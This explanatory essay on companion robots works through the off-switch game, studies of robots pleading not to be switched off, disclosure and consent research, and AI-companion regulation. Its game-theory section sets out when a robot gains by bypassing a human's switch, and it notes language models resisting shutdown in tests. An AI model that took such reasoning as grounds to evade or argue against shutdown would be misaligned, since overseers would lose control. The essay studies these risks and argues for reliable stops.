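Suppose the widow sounds low one evening, and her robot could ring her son. She knows whether she would want this, but the robot can only estimate it. It gives a 0.6 probability that the call would be worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it would be worth −10 (the numbers are invented).

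| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Ring at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) | 2 |
| Switch itself off | no call | 0 |
| Propose the call and wait, if she always judges rightly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because she will allow the call if she wants it and stop it if she doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a person who always judges rightly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. Its advantage over the next best choice is the smaller of the expected gain from good actions (0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected loss from bad ones (0.4 × 10 = 4). Here, waiting is better than ringing at once by 4.

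The robot's uncertainty about what the widow wants is essential, because a robot that was certain she wanted the call would learn nothing from her answer. If it expected her to agree, it would have no reason to bypass her, but even a small chance that she would wrongly refuse would make calling without asking the better choice.

People make mistakes, so let *r* be the share of bad actions that the widow fails to stop. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × *r* × 10, or 6 − 4*r*. If she misses half of them, waiting is worth 4. If she misses all of them (*r* = 1), it is worth 2, the same as ringing at once, so her switch adds no value.

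As long as *r* is below 1, though, waiting remains the better choice. A person's reluctance to press the switch makes it less useful but does not alone give the robot a reason to disable it, whereas pressing it wrongly can. If she also stops a share *q* of the good calls, waiting is worth 6(1 − *q*) − 4*r*. When both mistakes are equally common, this becomes 6 − 10*r*, and the robot does better to bypass her once she is wrong more than 40% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula that covers both kinds of mistake.

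Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. They model people as more likely to err when little is at stake, and find that a robot's reason to wait grows as the robot becomes more uncertain and shrinks as the person becomes less reliable. A designer could strengthen that reason by making the robot less sure of what people want, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants does less good for its user, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

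### Objections to the game

The most doubtful assumption for a home robot is that it works for the person who holds the switch. Suppose the provider has instead tuned the robot to maximise minutes of use, and leaving it on would yield 20 more minutes this evening. Staying on regardless of the user's wishes is worth 20 to the robot. Waiting for her decision is worth 20 only if she is certain to leave it on, and less otherwise. Her wish to switch it off gives the robot no information about its objective, since the minutes count whether or not she enjoys them. If the robot's goal is to do what is best for the provider, the theorem implies that it has a reason to respect the provider's switch but not hers.

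The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show what happens when she does not. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has a piece of code that suits only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

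| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs code for version 1.0 without permission and waits only with the other kind, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best policy the assistant bypasses her half the time, even though she is rational and it shares her goal. Giving her more information, or the assistant less, can make it best for the assistant to defer to her less. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, but a home robot with cameras and months of recordings could hardly do that before every action.

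Garber and colleagues also point to earlier work on the assumption that consulting the person has no downside. In the phone call example, waiting is better than ringing at once by 4(1 − *r*). If waking the widow to consult her reduced this benefit by 1, it would be worth doing only if *r* were below 0.75. Even a well-meaning robot therefore has little reason to keep consulting a user who hardly ever refuses.

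The theorem works because the person's choice gives the robot free information, which, by a standard result in decision theory, never makes a rational agent worse off on average. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier version of the game in which the robot never learns the person's preferences, and reproduces the original results with machine learning models that do learn them.

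Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their game consists of a single decision and that the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, use those sources to learn what the person wants, and only then decide whether to act.

These objections concern one proposed solution, but the problem is more general. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems about agents that are supposed to shut down when a button is pressed, not interfere with the button, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The theorems suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Wängberg and colleagues list other approaches, such as making an agent indifferent to shutdown, preventing it from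 learning that shutdown is possible, or making it prefer to be off, though an agent with that preference would be of little use as a companion.

Today's generative robots do not calculate expected values before they speak, so the game shows what training should aim for rather than how these robots work. Some language models have nonetheless resisted shutdown in researchers' tests.

Adults generally expect to be able to switch off their own appliances even when doing so is a mistake. This is also a reason not to rely on a home robot's goals at all, because the game justifies a stop by its results, so the robot has a reason to obey only while the person's judgement is good enough. If the widow stops a call to her son that would have cheered her up, that is still her decision. A circuit that the robot's software cannot alter lets her switch the robot off whatever its goals are, at least if it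 can lose power without falling. The robot could still talk her out of using the circuit. In the game, the robot can bypass the person but cannot change her mind, whereas a social robot might be able to raise *r*.

### When a robot asks to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues measured how long people took to switch off a robot that begged them not to. Each participant teamed up with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face, to play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which made either clever or poor suggestions. It was also either agreeable, politely offering its suggestions, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

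The instructions said that participants would have to switch the robot off after the game and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to plead. Participants switched it off with a dial, and its speech slowed as they turned it. Their average times, from the order until they had turned the dial fully, were:

| Robot's suggestions | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
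|---|---|---|
| Poor | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Clever | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

People took almost three times as long to switch off the agreeable, clever robot as the disagreeable one that gave poor advice, but all 38 participants in the analysis switched it off. Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results because each group had only eight or 11 people, and times varied widely in the slowest group. Some of the delay may have been time spent listening, since the clock ran while the robot pleaded. The robot pleaded with everyone, so the experiment cannot show how much difference the pleading made.

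Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested separately the effects of a robot's social manner and its protest at being switched off. They analysed data from 85 people, nearly all students, with an average age of about 23. Each person spent about ten minutes alone with a Nao robot, supposedly to test a new algorithm, while a hidden experimenter chose the robot's scripted replies. The participant and the robot planned a week of activities together, and then the robot asked the participant to make a series of choices, such as pizza or pasta.

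The robot was social with half of the participants, making jokes, talking about its birthday and claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others it was functional, politely recording each answer and moving on. A voice over the loudspeakers then announced that the computer needed time to save the data and that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. The experimenter had shown them the button, but nobody had mentioned this choice before. The robot stayed silent with about half of each group and begged the rest not to switch it off, adding, "I am scared that it will not brighten up again!"

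When the robot objected, 13 of 43 people (30%) left it on, compared with one of 42 (2%) when it was silent. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be from about 13 to 42 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be zero. Whether the robot had been social or functional made no significant difference to this choice.

Those who did switch it off took longer if it had objected, averaging 10 seconds compared with 4.7. The researchers started the clock after the objection had ended, so this delay was not listening time. The averages for the four groups were:

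| Earlier interaction | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The researchers had expected the longest delay after the social interaction. They suggest that people were confused by a sudden emotional outburst from a robot that had been purely functional, and needed time to make sense of it. This is plausible, but a few very slow people may also have raised that group's average, since its times varied enormously. The result also fits poorly with Bartneck's finding that people took longer to switch off an agreeable robot. However, the two studies made their robots likeable in different ways, one with jokes and talk of birthdays and the other with good manners, and both had small groups. For now, there is better evidence that a protest makes people reluctant to switch a robot off than that a likeable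 personality does.

The 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because it had said it was afraid. Six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a free choice, two wanted to see whether the interaction would continue, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the robot's behaviour. The two most common reasons were based on the robot's scripted fear or wishes. A minority of the answers had nothing to do with sympathy, so the 30% figure somewhat overstates how many people the plea moved.

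The social robot also left people slightly more stressed after the decision, apparently because they liked it better. Participants who had negative attitudes to robots, or little enthusiasm for technology, took about as long to switch the robot off whether or not it objected. The people who took longer when it objected were those who viewed robots favourably, and they are presumably also the most likely to buy a companion robot.

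All of Bartneck's participants switched off a pleading robot, but nearly a third of Horstmann's did not. The main reason may be that Bartneck's participants were told to switch it off, while Horstmann's were told only that they could. Horstmann and colleagues cite another experiment in which everyone obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer. Their own participants differed widely on whether they had been given a request or a free choice, so some may have switched the robot off to oblige the experimenter. At home nobody gives such an instruction, so a user who hesitates when the robot pleads has only her own judgement to rely on.

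### From hesitation to *r*

Putting these figures into the off-switch game shows how much a protest might reduce the value of the off switch. If *r* equaled the share of people who left a silent robot on, about 0.02, deferring to the person in the earlier example would be worth 5.9. If it equaled the share who left the protesting robot on, about 0.30, deferring would be worth 4.8. Letting the robot act at once is worth 2, so the protest would reduce the switch's advantage over that option by more than a quarter.

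This study is an illustration, not an estimate of *r*, the share of harmful actions that people fail to stop. Nao was doing nothing harmful, and participants lost nothing by leaving it on. People might act much faster if a robot were gripping someone's arm. But participants had known the robot for only ten minutes, and an owner who had grown attached to a robot over a year might find its plea harder to ignore.

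Delay in switching a robot off can matter too. After the functional interaction, people hesitated about ten seconds longer when the robot protested. A robot moving at half a metre per second, slower than most people walk, would cover five metres in that time.

Many participants in the study also had trouble using the off button. On this Nao, a single press produced a status report, and only holding the button down switched the robot off. Of the 71 people who tried, 35 needed more than one attempt, and 11 needed the experimenter's help. These were healthy young adults, many on technical courses, who had seen a demonstration less than an hour before. An 84-year-old with stiff fingers could want to switch her robot off and be unable to.

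### Designing a stop people will use

A robot should not plead with a user who starts to switch it off, whether by claiming to be afraid, looking sad or asking her to reconsider. Bartneck and colleagues recommended making robots intelligent and agreeable so that people would perceive them as more alive, but their results are also a reason for caution when someone may need to stop the machine. Even if a provider never deliberately writes a plea, a generative robot tuned to increase the time users spend with it could learn to respond to being switched off with appeals much like those that companion apps make when users say goodbye.

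When a user switches a robot off, it is worth allowing the robot to warn her how the stop will affect her, for example by saying "I am still holding your arm." A remark like "I will miss you" concerns only the robot, and misleads her if the robot has no feelings. Even when a warning is useful, the robot should not wait for an answer before stopping. A humanoid could say that it is about to sit down, then sit down and switch off.

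People should also be able to stop a robot without having a conversation with it. The generative Pepper often misheard people, and they could not interrupt it. A language model could also respond to "stop" by discussing the request. A spoken command is convenient for someone who has fallen and can't reach the robot, but it should trigger the stop directly, without going through the model that generates the robot's replies. The robot should also have a large button that works with one light press, and perhaps another on a pendant like those that older people already wear to call for help.

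Makers have to protect the switch against accidents and misuse, which ISO's 2024 draft also covers. They could let anyone in the room stop the robot but limit who can start it again. The provider should not be able to restart it remotely, because the company could then overrule the widow whenever it chose.

Switching a robot off should also have as few drawbacks for the user as possible. Bartneck's participants believed that they were erasing a personality forever, and most owners should never have so strong a reason to hesitate. An owner who knows that her robot keeps its memory when it is off has less to feel guilty about. If the robot also reminds her to take her tablets and raises the alarm when she falls, she has good reason to leave it on even when it bothers her, so those functions should keep working on a separate device. A separate switch for emotional behaviour might be enough for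 someone who objects only to the robot's displays of feeling.

If the widow turned her robot off every night, using the switch might come to feel ordinary and she might hesitate less in an emergency, though Horstmann and colleagues leave the long-term effects of repeated switching to future research. Makers could test this before selling a robot by having older people live with it for several months, some switching it off daily, and then staging a harmless fault, such as the robot staying in the bedroom when told to leave. The share of people who left it running would estimate *r* more directly than either experiment can.

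## Making robots less able to sway their users

A user who finds it easy to refuse a robot will need its off switch less often. Designers and researchers have proposed several ways to weaken a robot's influence, and each addresses a different cause.

| Measure | What it is meant to prevent | Tests with social robots |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the user that the robot is a machine without feelings | Trust or obligation based on a mind the robot lacks | Several, mostly with children |
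| Asking before persuading or touching her | Influence she has not agreed to | Apparently none, though one video study covers permission to share data |
| Less humanlike looks and displays of emotion | The automatic social response | A few, often small |
| Limiting what the robot knows about her | Appeals tailored to her | Only indirect evidence |
| Letting her set how social the robot is | Someone else deciding how much social pressure she lives with | Apparently none |

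### When people know better

In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) question an assumption behind both disclosure and consent, that people who understand a robot can decide sensibly how to respond to it. Informed consent in medicine and research requires people to understand what they are agreeing to and to agree freely. The researchers give four reasons why users of social robots may be unable to give such consent.

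Robots can sway their users partly through social cues such as faces, gaze and displayed emotion. These cues set off responses that people may be unable to suppress, much as viewers form bonds with film characters they know are fictional. Physical presence strengthens these responses. People attribute intentions even to a moving stick, and they feel sorrier for a robot in distress than for a character on a screen.

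Robots also have abilities that their appearance hides. A robot that closes its eyes may keep filming through a camera elsewhere on its body, and a sales robot could read a customer's face while searching everything she has posted online. Finally, a robot lacks the vulnerability that people share. Two friends who exchange secrets can each hurt the other, but a robot can draw out a user's secrets without taking that risk.

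Better information would solve only part of this problem. If the company tells the widow where the cameras are, she can undress in another room. But she may still feel that someone is listening, even after learning that the robot's steady gaze is only face-tracking software.

Berzuk and colleagues apply their argument to a 2012 study by Syamimi Shamsuddin and colleagues, in which an autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with a Nao robot. He showed fewer behaviours associated with autism than in class, and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. In such cases, parents consent for the child, often to terms they cannot negotiate and for a service they may feel he needs. The child may tell the robot secrets without realising that it can record them. Explaining the machine to his parents does not help him understand it. A ban on influencing him would not work either, because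 the robot's purpose is to change his behaviour.

Shamsuddin and colleagues mentioned the risk of "permanent attachment", but a 15-minute session with one child cannot show how likely it is. The session is also weak evidence of benefit, because a single session differs from ordinary lessons in many ways besides the robot. *UNICEF Guidance on AI for Children* (2021) describes a different approach, a robot designed with autistic children. During a three-week study, the children mostly chose and triggered the robot's behaviours themselves, and a researcher answered their questions about it. A child may be able to decide what a robot does next without understanding how it works.

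Berzuk and colleagues ask designers to consider congruence and autonomy. Congruence is the match between what a robot appears able to do and what it can do, and between what the user believes and the truth. They think every social robot gives some false impression, so designers should at least avoid false impressions about anything that matters to the user's consent. Designers should protect the user's autonomy above all by not steering the initial decision about whether to deal with the robot. The paper also compares robot companies to bars, which owe their customers a duty of care because they profit from a product that weakens judgement.

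The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Berzuk and colleagues cite the obedience experiment in which nearly half the participants kept working for a Nao robot, although the researchers had told them they could leave. Knowing this was clearly not enough for these people. But the experiment had no comparison group that was told less, and nobody explained to participants how the robot's prodding worked. Researchers would have to inform some people and not others to find out whether knowledge helps at all.

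### What disclosure changes

van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, did this with 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine. They knew of three earlier studies in which information had made little difference. Children still felt companionship with a robot after researchers had explained it and let them control it. Others credited a robot with free will after seeing someone program it. In the third study, children saw a robot as having thoughts and feelings whether an adult had introduced it as a machine or as a friend.

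Van Straten and colleagues suspected that these children had received the wrong information. A child can believe both that people built a robot and that it has a mind, so hearing that it is a machine need not change her view of its mind. In their own experiment, each child spent about 12 minutes playing a guessing game with a Nao, hearing a story and watching it dance. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. She told half of the children about human capacities that the robot lacked, explaining for instance that it could only say what was already in its computer. The other half heard unrelated facts, such as that fairy tales often feature dragons. The robot's own words were the same for everyone. The children then answered questions on scales from 1 to 5:

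| Average rating | Told what the robot lacked | Told unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Robot has humanlike mental capacities | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Robot is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| Closeness to the robot | 3.75 | 3.89 |

The explanations greatly changed what the children believed and moderately reduced their trust. The difference in closeness was not statistically significant, but the true reduction could plausibly have been as large as 0.4 points, about the same as the fall in trust.

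Two related experiments with children had different results. *The wizard and I* (2022) reports that 168 children saw a Nao robot as less humanlike when the researchers openly showed that a person was operating it, but felt just as close to it and trusted it as much. In *Transparent robots* (2023), which involved 276 children, the robot itself explained that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities, which reduced closeness and trust. Van Straten and colleagues had previously avoided having the robot explain itself, partly because a robot that describes its own limits may seem self-aware, but this does not seem to have stopped the explanation from working.

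Knowledge about a robot, especially about its lack of a mind, changes how children respond to it but is not enough to remove the response. Children who had heard 14 corrections in 12 minutes still rated their trust at almost 4 out of 5, and no home robot could correct its user that often for years. The ratings also do not show whether informed children would do less of what a robot asked. A law that only requires a robot to identify itself as a machine may achieve less than these experiments did.

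Most adults already know that robots have no feelings, so they learn less from disclosure. In *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception*, Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2021) showed 121 adults three videos of Pepper guiding a woman with arthritis through exercises. In one video, Pepper was warm, said it was pleased with her and claimed to empathise. In another, it mentioned that people had programmed it and suggested that her therapist would be impressed, without claiming to be impressed itself. In the third, it only gave instructions.

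On five-point scales, viewers rated the warm robot 4.02 for likeability, the candid one 3.87 and the plain one 3.31. For goodwill, the ratings were 3.90, 3.72 and 3.06 in the same order. On both measures, the candid robot kept almost four-fifths of the warm robot's advantage over the plain one. Viewers rated it about as trustworthy and expert as the warm robot. They would have given it slightly less responsibility for monitoring the patient than they would have given the warm robot, which suggests that candour may reduce overtrust a little.

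Winkle and colleagues treat likeability and credibility as signs of how persuasive a robot is. If they are right, a robot can be honest about its nature and remain nearly as persuasive. That would help a therapist whose patient keeps skipping her exercises, but it would also mean that honesty does little to weaken a robot's influence. However, the viewers only watched someone else exercise, and the researchers call for a test in person.

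Chatbot researchers disagree about whether it would help to remind users that a chatbot is not human. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), one team thinks that reminders during a chat could reduce users' reliance on the bot. In UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more and become more attached. It could also distress people who get support from a companion and are already sad that it is not a person. MSUToday (2026) adds that reminders need careful wording and timing. These predictions are about software, but an owner who is regularly reminded that her robot feels nothing might react in either way.

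### Asking for permission

In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) want robots to get consent through a conversation, because users may sign a form without thinking. Before using humanlike features to influence someone, the robot would discuss who is involved, what they want to achieve, which methods it may use and what could go wrong, giving examples. The widow might allow her robot to remind her about exercise twice and to mention her grandchildren, but not to look disappointed.

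Babel and colleagues have not tested this dialogue. The robot would already be influencing her when it asked for permission to do so. If she finds it awkward to refuse a polite robot, she may also find it awkward to refuse its request to be persuasive. A nurse or a relative with no stake in the answer could ask instead. The same problem arises when a robot asks before taking her arm. The request gives her time to pull away, which is reason enough to require it, but apparently no one has tested whether asking makes people freer to decline a robot's touch.

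The closest experiment is about sharing information. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, showed 200 adults four videos of a person meeting a human coach and a robot assistant. The robot was an animated figure on a screen, not a physical machine. It had data from the person's activity tracker and calendar, and told the coach, for example, that a "date night" might indicate intimate activity. The versions differed in whether the robot explained beforehand what it had inferred, whether it asked permission to share it, and whether it spoke up unprompted. Viewers imagined being the person and rated each robot from 1 to 7:

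| Explained its inferences | Asked permission | Spoke unprompted | Respect for privacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

Asking permission had a large effect on how appropriately the robot seemed to treat privacy and a smaller effect on trust. Explaining without asking had almost no effect. Nilgar and colleagues tested only four of the eight possible combinations, so they could not fully separate the effects of explaining from those of speaking unprompted.

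In the scripted video, the person agreed to share everything when the robot asked permission, so the request raised trust without keeping any information from the coach. People are right to value the chance to refuse, and in real use some would take it. But a provider could add a permission request to make customers more trusting, and a trusted robot may sway them more easily. The experiment did not measure influence, so it cannot show whether asking permission reduces it.

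### Designs that exploit social responses

Designers call features "dark patterns" when they exploit people's biases to push them into actions they do not want. Berzuk and colleagues give several examples for robots. A robot might hand someone an object but have no way of taking it back, so the person has to keep it. An always-listening device may give unclear instructions for limiting what it records. MIT's Boxie, which the paper describes as "adorable and unthreatening", obtained seemingly unlimited access to people's personal information. In a 2000 study by Youngme Moon, people also disclosed more intimate information to a computer after it had divulged "secrets" of its own.

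Cuteness is hard to regulate because it is also pleasant. *Human-Social Robots Interaction* (Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi, 2022) lists the features that make a robot cute: a round, often tilted head, big eyes, a childlike size and a proper name. These make people feel tender and protective, and more patient when the robot fails. A company does not necessarily do anything wrong by selling a cute robot to a child, but it does if it relies on the robot's charm to collect information that the family would have refused to type into a form.

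Carli and colleagues accept that humanlike design makes robots easier to use and more effective, but they consider it manipulative when it impairs people's ability to make free and conscious decisions. They describe how Pepper scratches its head or thinks aloud while its software prepares an answer. This fills an awkward silence, but it also makes people more likely to believe that the robot has pondered its reply. A small light would signal the delay without making the answer seem more credible.

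Carli and colleagues propose using the principle of human dignity to decide, case by case, how much humanlikeness is acceptable given the type of robot, its users and its task. A tilted head might then be acceptable on a museum guide but not on a robot that sells insurance to people with dementia. The principle has supported reforms such as bans on torture, but Carli and colleagues leave the procedure for applying it to future work, and two conscientious designers could disagree about what it requires of a particular robot. They also warn that such designs can cause addiction by activating the same brain area as drugs. The studies they cite for this are about babies' faces and slot machines, so the warning goes beyond the evidence on robots.

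### Whether displayed emotion is deception

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots in aged care deceive the people they seem to care for. Older people want someone to care about them, and a robot cannot care, so it can satisfy them only by giving the false impression that it does. The Sparrows also held that people have a duty to see the world accurately, which makes the resulting comfort a delusion, even if it is pleasant. Noel and Amanda Sharkey added that when older people treat robotic babies or animals as living beings, this infringes their dignity.

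The philosopher John Danaher is more lenient. He distinguishes lies about the world from false impressions of the robot itself. He thinks the worst deception is hiding a capacity the robot has, because people then lower their guard. Painted eyes that cannot see do not betray anyone, unless the robot averts them while filming through a hidden camera. Danaher also thinks we should judge robots by their outward behaviour, since we cannot observe other people's inner states either. Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley make a related point about nurses, whom we expect to behave kindly whatever they feel.

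Berzuk and colleagues object that pretending to a capacity can be dangerous too, because people may trust the robot to use it. Some people who exercised with the robot Pepper in an earlier study by Winkle and colleagues made this complaint, because it gave them encouraging feedback without closely monitoring how they moved. Far fewer minded its friendliness. Only three of the 52 people who met a version that showed interest in them or claimed to share their opinions found this unacceptable. Many said that it was obviously a robot, and one remarked that therapists also ask how people are, whether or not the therapist wants to see them. *Robot Deception*, from Neuroscience News, describes a survey of nearly 500 people, who disapproved most of hidden capacities, such as a cleaning robot's secret filming. They were more tolerant of a lie that spared a patient emotional pain.

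Winkle's participants were not a vulnerable group, and a person with dementia may well believe that a robot is sad. But even for people who don't believe it, the dispute over deception doesn't settle whether the robot is manipulative, because it can influence them without giving them a false belief. If the widow knows that her robot feels nothing, its sad face does not deceive her, but she may still get out of her chair because disappointing it is unpleasant.

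Babel and colleagues grade robots by what they claim about themselves. At Level 0, a robot makes no humanlike claims, like an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner. At Level 1, it has humanlike features but openly says it is only a machine. At Level 2, it speaks as an "I" with aims of its own and does not correct the user's impressions. At Level 3, it claims feelings, desires or a lasting self. They recommend Level 1 for most purposes. In their view, Level 2 needs a strong reason, such as better health or learning, and Level 3 would be permissible only in rare cases, such as preventing a suicide until human help arrives.

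On this scale, Misty reached Level 3 by telling people that a walk would make it happy, even though the goal was only to get them off a sofa. Babel and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which a Nao tried to change people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot influenced people much more when it said, "it would make me happy if you used my guess", than when it cited its computer vision. This contrasts with the small gap between Winkle's warm and candid robots. Claimed feelings may affect people's behavior more than their ratings of a robot suggest, or a simple appeal may work better than a technical argument.

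### What social cues are good for

A robot without social cues would be harder to live with. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of a robot that hesitates before removing a plate from a restaurant table, which increases the diner's control by giving them time to object. Social behaviour can also help people do what they came to do. In the earlier experiment by Winkle and colleagues, people could stop exercising whenever they liked, and they did significantly more repetitions with a Pepper robot that showed interest in them or shared their opinions than with a neutral one.

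The same feature of a robot can both benefit its users and put them at risk. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes a study in which people imagined an emotionally skilled chatbot sitting beside them in their room. They felt closer to it and reported greater psychological benefits, but their desire for offline relationships also declined more steeply. They had only watched a video demonstration, so their answers are weak evidence about life with a robot.

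*Children and robots future friends* (University of Amsterdam, 2021) reports van Straten's conclusion that children may see robots as potential friends even if they understand the machines' limits. A teacher might therefore be honest with children about a friendly robot and still keep much of the benefit of their bond with it, though the provider would also keep some of its influence.

Making a robot look less human would probably achieve little. People obeyed a modified Roomba about as long as a Nao, and BlockBot's owners grew fond of a cube that could not speak. What people do with a robot may matter more. In *Exploring Children's Preferences for Taking Care of a Social Robot* (2022), children who did caretaking tasks designed to build a connection felt closer to the robot than children who did practical tasks, though only ten children took part.

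Making a robot show less emotion is a more direct measure, but the main test with older people was too small to settle whether it works. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020), a Pepper robot gave eight educational sessions over four weeks in two retirement villages. The analysis covered 14 people aged 61 to 90, ten of whom met both an emotional and an unemotional version. The robot's emotional displays did not seem to affect attachment or acceptance. However, a study this small could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a robot that gives lessons twice a week has little chance to become anyone's confidant. In the larger trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, people were less sad to part from the more formal versions.

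For now, it seems sensible to keep cues that show the user what the robot is doing or about to do, and to remove claims of feeling that put pressure on her decisions. A robot could look towards the cup it is about to pick up, but not look hurt when she declines a drink. This would not remove all influence, because gaze also makes people more likely to comply.

### Limits and settings

Limiting what a robot knows about its user should make its appeals less closely tailored to that person. Berzuk and colleagues cite a field experiment in which a robot asked passers-by for help, and people helped it for nearly 30% longer when it used a script that matched their cultural background. Generative agents also became more persuasive when they had information about the user. But nobody seems to have taken such information away from a robot that someone lives with and measured whether it sways them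 less.

A robot that helps with physiotherapy needs information about a user's painful knee, so banning it from using any personal information would make it worse at its job. The provider could instead limit what the robot uses each fact for. The robot might use information about the knee to plan exercises but have no access to it, or to a record of lonely evenings, when the subscription is due for renewal. In interviews for Bell, Kwesi and colleagues' *Is it always watching?* (2025), 19 American adults wanted tangible privacy controls and signs that a home robot was collecting data. For children, they preferred a robot that asked permission each time it used their information. The interviews did not test whether such controls would reduce a robot's influence.

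Winkle and colleagues propose letting users set how humanlike a robot is, because people's tastes differ. About half of their viewers (60 of 121) would have preferred to work with the warm Pepper, and the rest were split between the candid and plain versions. Some chose the plain robot even though they thought another version would motivate them more. With a setting, they could choose a robot that leaves them alone and accept being less motivated.

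The proposal is untested, and it has a weakness as a way to protect people. Lonely users may choose the warmest setting and be the most vulnerable to it. Others may keep the provider's default, as many people did with the robot arm's control dial. A plain default that the user could make warmer, but the provider could not change remotely, would at least leave that choice to the user.

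## Laws and standards on dependence and control

A provider that earns more when people talk longer has little reason to give up control over how warm its robots are unless a law obliges it to. How well a law protects the widow depends on whether anyone outside the company would notice a breach, and on what the company would lose if they did. The main rules stood as follows on 5 December 2026:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status | Robots with bodies |
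|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures on humanlike AI services | Providers serving the public in China, and app stores | In force since 15 July 2026 | Probably, if they imitate a person and offer lasting emotional contact |
| China: ethics guidelines for intelligent robots | Researchers and developers | Guidance issued on 30 November 2026 | Yes |
| China: ethics standard for humanoids | Developers, makers, operators and recyclers | Planned; comments close on 9 December | Humanoids only |
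| EU: AI Act, ban on manipulation | Companies that supply or use AI systems | In force; the ban has applied since February 2025 | Yes |
| EU: Machinery Regulation | Makers, importers and distributors | Adopted; applies from January 2027 | Yes, apart from some household appliances |
| EU: KIDS Act | Providers of AI companions and chatbots that minors can use | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | Unclear |
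| California: SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 | Probably, if they keep up a relationship with the user |
| BS 8611 and IEEE 7001 | Only those who choose to follow them | Published | Yes |

### China's rules on humanlike services

China's Interim Measures are the broadest of the rules in force. Five government agencies issued them jointly, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The measures cover AI services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt if they don't involve this kind of interaction.

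The definition does not mention physical bodies. In their commentary *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers in China, count children's companion toys among the physical products that interact with people emotionally, and advise companies that one product can fall under several sets of rules. The widow's generative robot would almost certainly meet the definition, but Paro probably would not, because it imitates a seal rather than a person.

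According to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the Measures (2026), providers must not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also must not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and prominently warn anyone who shows signs of overdependence. Those that serve older people must also explain the risks clearly and respond promptly to requests for help.

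The provider's most concrete duty is to end the service promptly when a user asks to stop, by voice or otherwise, and not to hold the user back by continuing the conversation. Most of the farewell appeals that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps would break this rule. The rule would also cover a robot that answered "goodbye" with a plea to stay, though perhaps not one that silently followed its owner to the door. The two-hour reminder suits robots less well, because a robot that chats on and off all day may never reach two hours of continuous use.

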